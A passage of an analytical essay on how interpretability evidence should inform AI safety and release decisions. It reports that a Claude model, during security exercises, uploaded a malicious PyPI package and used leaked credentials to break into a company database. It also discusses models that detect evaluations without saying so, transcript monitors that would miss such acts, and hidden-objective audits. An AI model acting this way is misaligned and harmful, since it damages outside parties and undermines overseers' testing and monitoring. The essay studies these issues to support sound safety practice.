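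The same reasoning shows how good a safety test has to be. To bring *p* from 5% down to 1%, a passing result must be about 5.2 times as likely for a safe model as for a hazardous one. If safe models always pass, the test has to catch at least 81% of hazardous models. If *p* starts at 50%, the test has to catch about 99% of them to bring it down to 1%.

The stability of a claim can't stand in for *p*, since a claim can meet Mahale's criterion and still be false.

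The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A developer bears the loss from a delay, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a missed hazard. If the developer counts only a tenth of *M* in this example, its threshold rises from 1% to about 9%.

### Four claims a decision may need

"The model is safe" can rest on several claims about its mechanisms, and each needs different evidence.

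| Claim | Good evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful mechanism is present | Switching it on or off changes the harmful behavior on new inputs | The intervention itself created the behavior |
| No harmful mechanism is present | Methods that reliably find planted mechanisms of this kind find none | The mechanism is somewhere nobody looked |
| A fix removed the mechanism | A fresh search of the changed model finds nothing, and attempts to bring the behavior back fail | Another pathway takes over |
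| A monitor will keep working | It continues to catch known cases mixed into live traffic | The inputs change and the monitor fails without warning |

Agreement between methods is much better evidence that a mechanism is present than that it is absent. When several methods find the same mechanism, researchers have something specific to test by intervention. A mechanism that none of them finds may still exist, because the methods may all miss it for the same reason.

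Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hazard, and three methods search for it. Each catches 80% of hazards and never raises a false alarm. If their misses are independent, all three miss a hazard only 0.8% of the time, so three clean results lower the probability of a hazard to 0.09%. Now suppose 15% of hazards can't be detected by any of the three methods, perhaps because the mechanism is spread over too many components, and each method independently catches 80% of the rest. Three clean results then leave a 1.7% probability of a hazard, which is above the 1% threshold. Ten methods with the same limitation would lower it only to 1.6%.

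Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a search covered. For example, finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores is much weaker evidence than showing that none exists. If the researchers searched a replacement model, the result is even weaker evidence about the original.

The standard of evidence also differs between the two claims. If a hazard probability above 1% is enough to justify a delay, a finding that a harmful mechanism may be present can justify one even if the finding is probably wrong. An explanation that is too unstable to publish as established can therefore still be a good reason to wait.

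Claims about fixes have to account for backup mechanisms like the ones in GPT-2. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that a deception circuit is gone, when removing it has caused a backup pathway to emerge. Claims about monitors are predictions, so a single test before release cannot establish them. If a monitor stops recognizing a concept when it is expressed in new slang or another language, it raises no error.

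### When the model recognizes a test

Results from test inputs may not hold in deployment, especially if the model can tell the two apart. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes how Anthropic decoded the activations of its Claude models into text. The text indicated that the model registered 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark as evaluations, but under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic noted in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model does not always say when it is aware of being evaluated.

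If a harmful mechanism operates only when nothing suggests a test, it will be inactive in every experiment that uses test prompts. Varying the ablation, the metric or the search method won't reveal it. Researchers would have to study activations from real use, or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. The suppression experiment needs a control that suppresses something unrelated, since any large change to the activations could change the model's behavior.

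### What internal evidence changed in 2026

Anthropic had to choose between two explanations of serious incidents in 2026. During security exercises, several Claude models attacked real companies' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. It then used login details leaked from one of the affected machines to enter a security company's database.

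Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated, so they appeared to have made an honest mistake. After a longer investigation, the company blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The first explanation implies that test systems need better isolation, while the second implies that the models need to change as well.

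The strongest evidence for the new explanation came from behavior. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool separately, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the target was real. The model now acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only after a message stated outright that the server was live on the public internet.

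Anthropic also examined the model's activations with two tools. The first, a natural language autoencoder, is a network that translates activations into paragraphs of English. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model described the environment as simulated, the translation indicated that it was real. The second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It registered words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

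Anthropic calls these results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive". The two tools give consistent results, but both interpret activations from the same model on the same transcript, and the autoencoder's output can be made up. To interpret the 44 steps, we would need to know how often the autoencoder produces the same signal when the environment really is simulated. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the internal evidence, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The case that the model acted recklessly would hold without the internal evidence.

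The investigation also shows that claims about fixes and monitors are hard to support. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this experiment, so it is unclear what they would do on the real internet. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

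Internal evidence had less visible influence on whether Anthropic released a model. Anthropic reported in its June system card that interpretability analyses indicated Mythos 5 was aware, while taking reckless actions, that they were transgressive. The company released the model, and later said that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, but it did so because of the model's increased capabilities.

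Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a broader search. An AI investigator used the autoencoder to look for differences between what the model's activations represented and what it wrote. In some cases, the model made something up while its activations represented it as made up. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. But behavioral monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, and the activations came from an early version of the model. The search could help explain known problems but was unlikely to find one that monitoring had missed.

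The same card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments. Anthropic raised the rating because there was more uncertainty after the security incidents, though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low".

OpenAI also cites behavioral evidence in its published case for releasing GPT-6 Astra. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what such tests can establish.

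Internal signals have a clearer effect on individual conversations. In Fable 5.1, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic for signs of cyberattacks. It passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. OpenAI added similar classifiers to GPT-5.6. These systems don't need a complete explanation of how the model plans an attack. Developers can measure how many attacks the systems catch, and a false alarm at the first stage does little harm because a second check follows.

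### Audits where someone knows the answer

Researchers can measure how much interpretability helps an audit by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams, which could examine the model's weights and training data, succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective. The exercise supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers as well as using sparse autoencoders.

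Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to isolate it. (This is a different Zhong from the one who studied the Clock and the Pizza.) They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a misleading explanation, and some were not trained to explain it.

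An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each copy and had to predict that copy's other decisions. It could also receive the output of one interpretability tool. The table gives its average accuracy.

| Information or method | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Adding the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
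| Adding relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Adding gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Adding sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Adding circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Ten decisions, with a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, relevance patching helped most. Ordinary gradients added nearly three points, and most other internal methods did about as well as the ten decisions alone. Circuit tracing did slightly worse in two of the three conditions.

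The gains look more modest next to the last row, where a simple program used only the ten decisions but assumed that the rule was a decision tree. It did about as well as the auditor with gradients, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as having gradients. Auditors of a real model rarely know what form the rule takes.

Zhong and colleagues then checked what the tools were measuring by comparing the importance scores that each tool gave to different pieces of information in one group of models. Whether a piece of information was part of the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% in the gradients' scores, but at most about 2% for the other tools they analyzed. For the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into word predictions, 47% of the variation depended only on which piece of information was being scored, such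 as a car's color. Two tools with this bias could agree because they highlight the same information for every model, without revealing anything about the rule.

The benchmark uses small models and simple rules, and the auditor could not choose its own questions. A method that fails here might still work on other tasks. But real audits are likely to be harder, and even here the auditor's accuracy on the most complex rules was only 57 to 61%, whichever tool it had.

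### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include the system's general logic, the main design choices, and how the provider tested it. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so a language model could become part of one if a company used it to screen job applicants. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

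Neither provision requires a circuit or specifies how stable an explanation must be. A provider who includes a mechanistic explanation in the documentation should therefore state the conditions under which it holds, since another competent analyst might find a different circuit. Article 86 concerns individual decisions, and a circuit that describes a thousand applications on average may be wrong about a particular applicant. The duty to explain also falls on the organization using the system, which may not have access to the model's activations.

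Kästner and Crook think that Article 14 of the Act, which requires human oversight, gives a stronger reason for interpretability. Under this article, the person overseeing a high-risk system must "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. Kästner and Crook argue that this requires knowing how the system is organized internally. But extensive testing can also reveal limitations, so the Act leaves room for other kinds of evidence.

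An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to systems in regulated products.

### Should safety depend on interpretability?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the skeptics' case. It compares neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can understand only a short explanation. A short explanation leaves out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

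Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in the field. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding components of the Chinchilla model involved in one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind gave them lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and control patterns of activity across many neurons without trying to explain each part.

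Kästner and Crook defend interpretability on the grounds that testing can never cover every input. They imagine an airport scanner that written labels could fool as easily as they fooled CLIP, a weakness that ordinary reliability tests would not reveal. Anthropic researchers have made a related argument that a deceptive model may be able to control its output, but that it may be very hard for the model to avoid representing the deception internally.

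The need for internal evidence may also be growing. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This greater need does not make existing internal methods more reliable.

The skeptics' argument about unusual cases is strongest against claims that a model has no harmful mechanisms, because a short explanation can't rule out every one in a model with billions of weights. The argument is weaker against claims that a model has a particular harmful mechanism, since researchers can find one without explaining the rest of the model. Recent practice partly supports both sides. Developers now rely on internal signals to screen conversations, but they use probes that detect broad patterns of activity, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. In *Pando*,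 circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

The CLIP example also suggests that internal findings can guide behavioral tests. Once researchers know that the same neurons respond to images and text, they can predict that labels will fool the model and test this by sticking labels on objects. The test result is valid even if they misinterpreted the neurons. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend interpretability as one of several layers of protection, so that behavioral safeguards can catch what it misses.

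### When rival explanations call for different actions

Sometimes researchers have to act before they can tell which explanation is right. If the probability of the hazard is above the threshold, a sensible rule is to act on whichever explanation calls for more caution until a test can distinguish between them. In the PyPI case, that would have meant isolating the test systems and treating the model as reckless while the investigation continued. If the "honest mistake" explanation was wrong, acting on it alone would have left the model's behavior unchanged.

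The cautious explanation should first pass basic tests, such as comparison with a random network. Otherwise, anyone could delay a release indefinitely by proposing an alarming mechanism. The rule also needs a named experiment for which the explanations predict different results, because without one, nothing determines when the delay ends.

Delaying deployment causes losses that researchers can estimate in advance. Suppose that each week of delay causes a loss of *d*, a missed hazard would cause a loss of 1,000*d*, and the probability of the hazard is 5%. Deploying now has an expected loss of 50*d*. If a test would settle the question in four weeks, the loss from waiting is 4*d*, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If the test would take a year, the loss from waiting is 52*d*, slightly more than from deploying now. A partial measure may then be better, such as releasing the model to fewer users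 or blocking the uses that the hazard affects. These figures assume that the test gives the right answer, and a less reliable test would justify a shorter wait.

Delaying a new model can be the less cautious choice if it keeps a worse-behaved model in use. If the 80% and 30% rates of harmful action in Anthropic's simulation carried over to real use, withholding the newer model because of an unproven mechanism could cause more harm than releasing it, unless the company also withdrew the older one. The harm from delay, *D*, has to include this, which raises the threshold for deployment.
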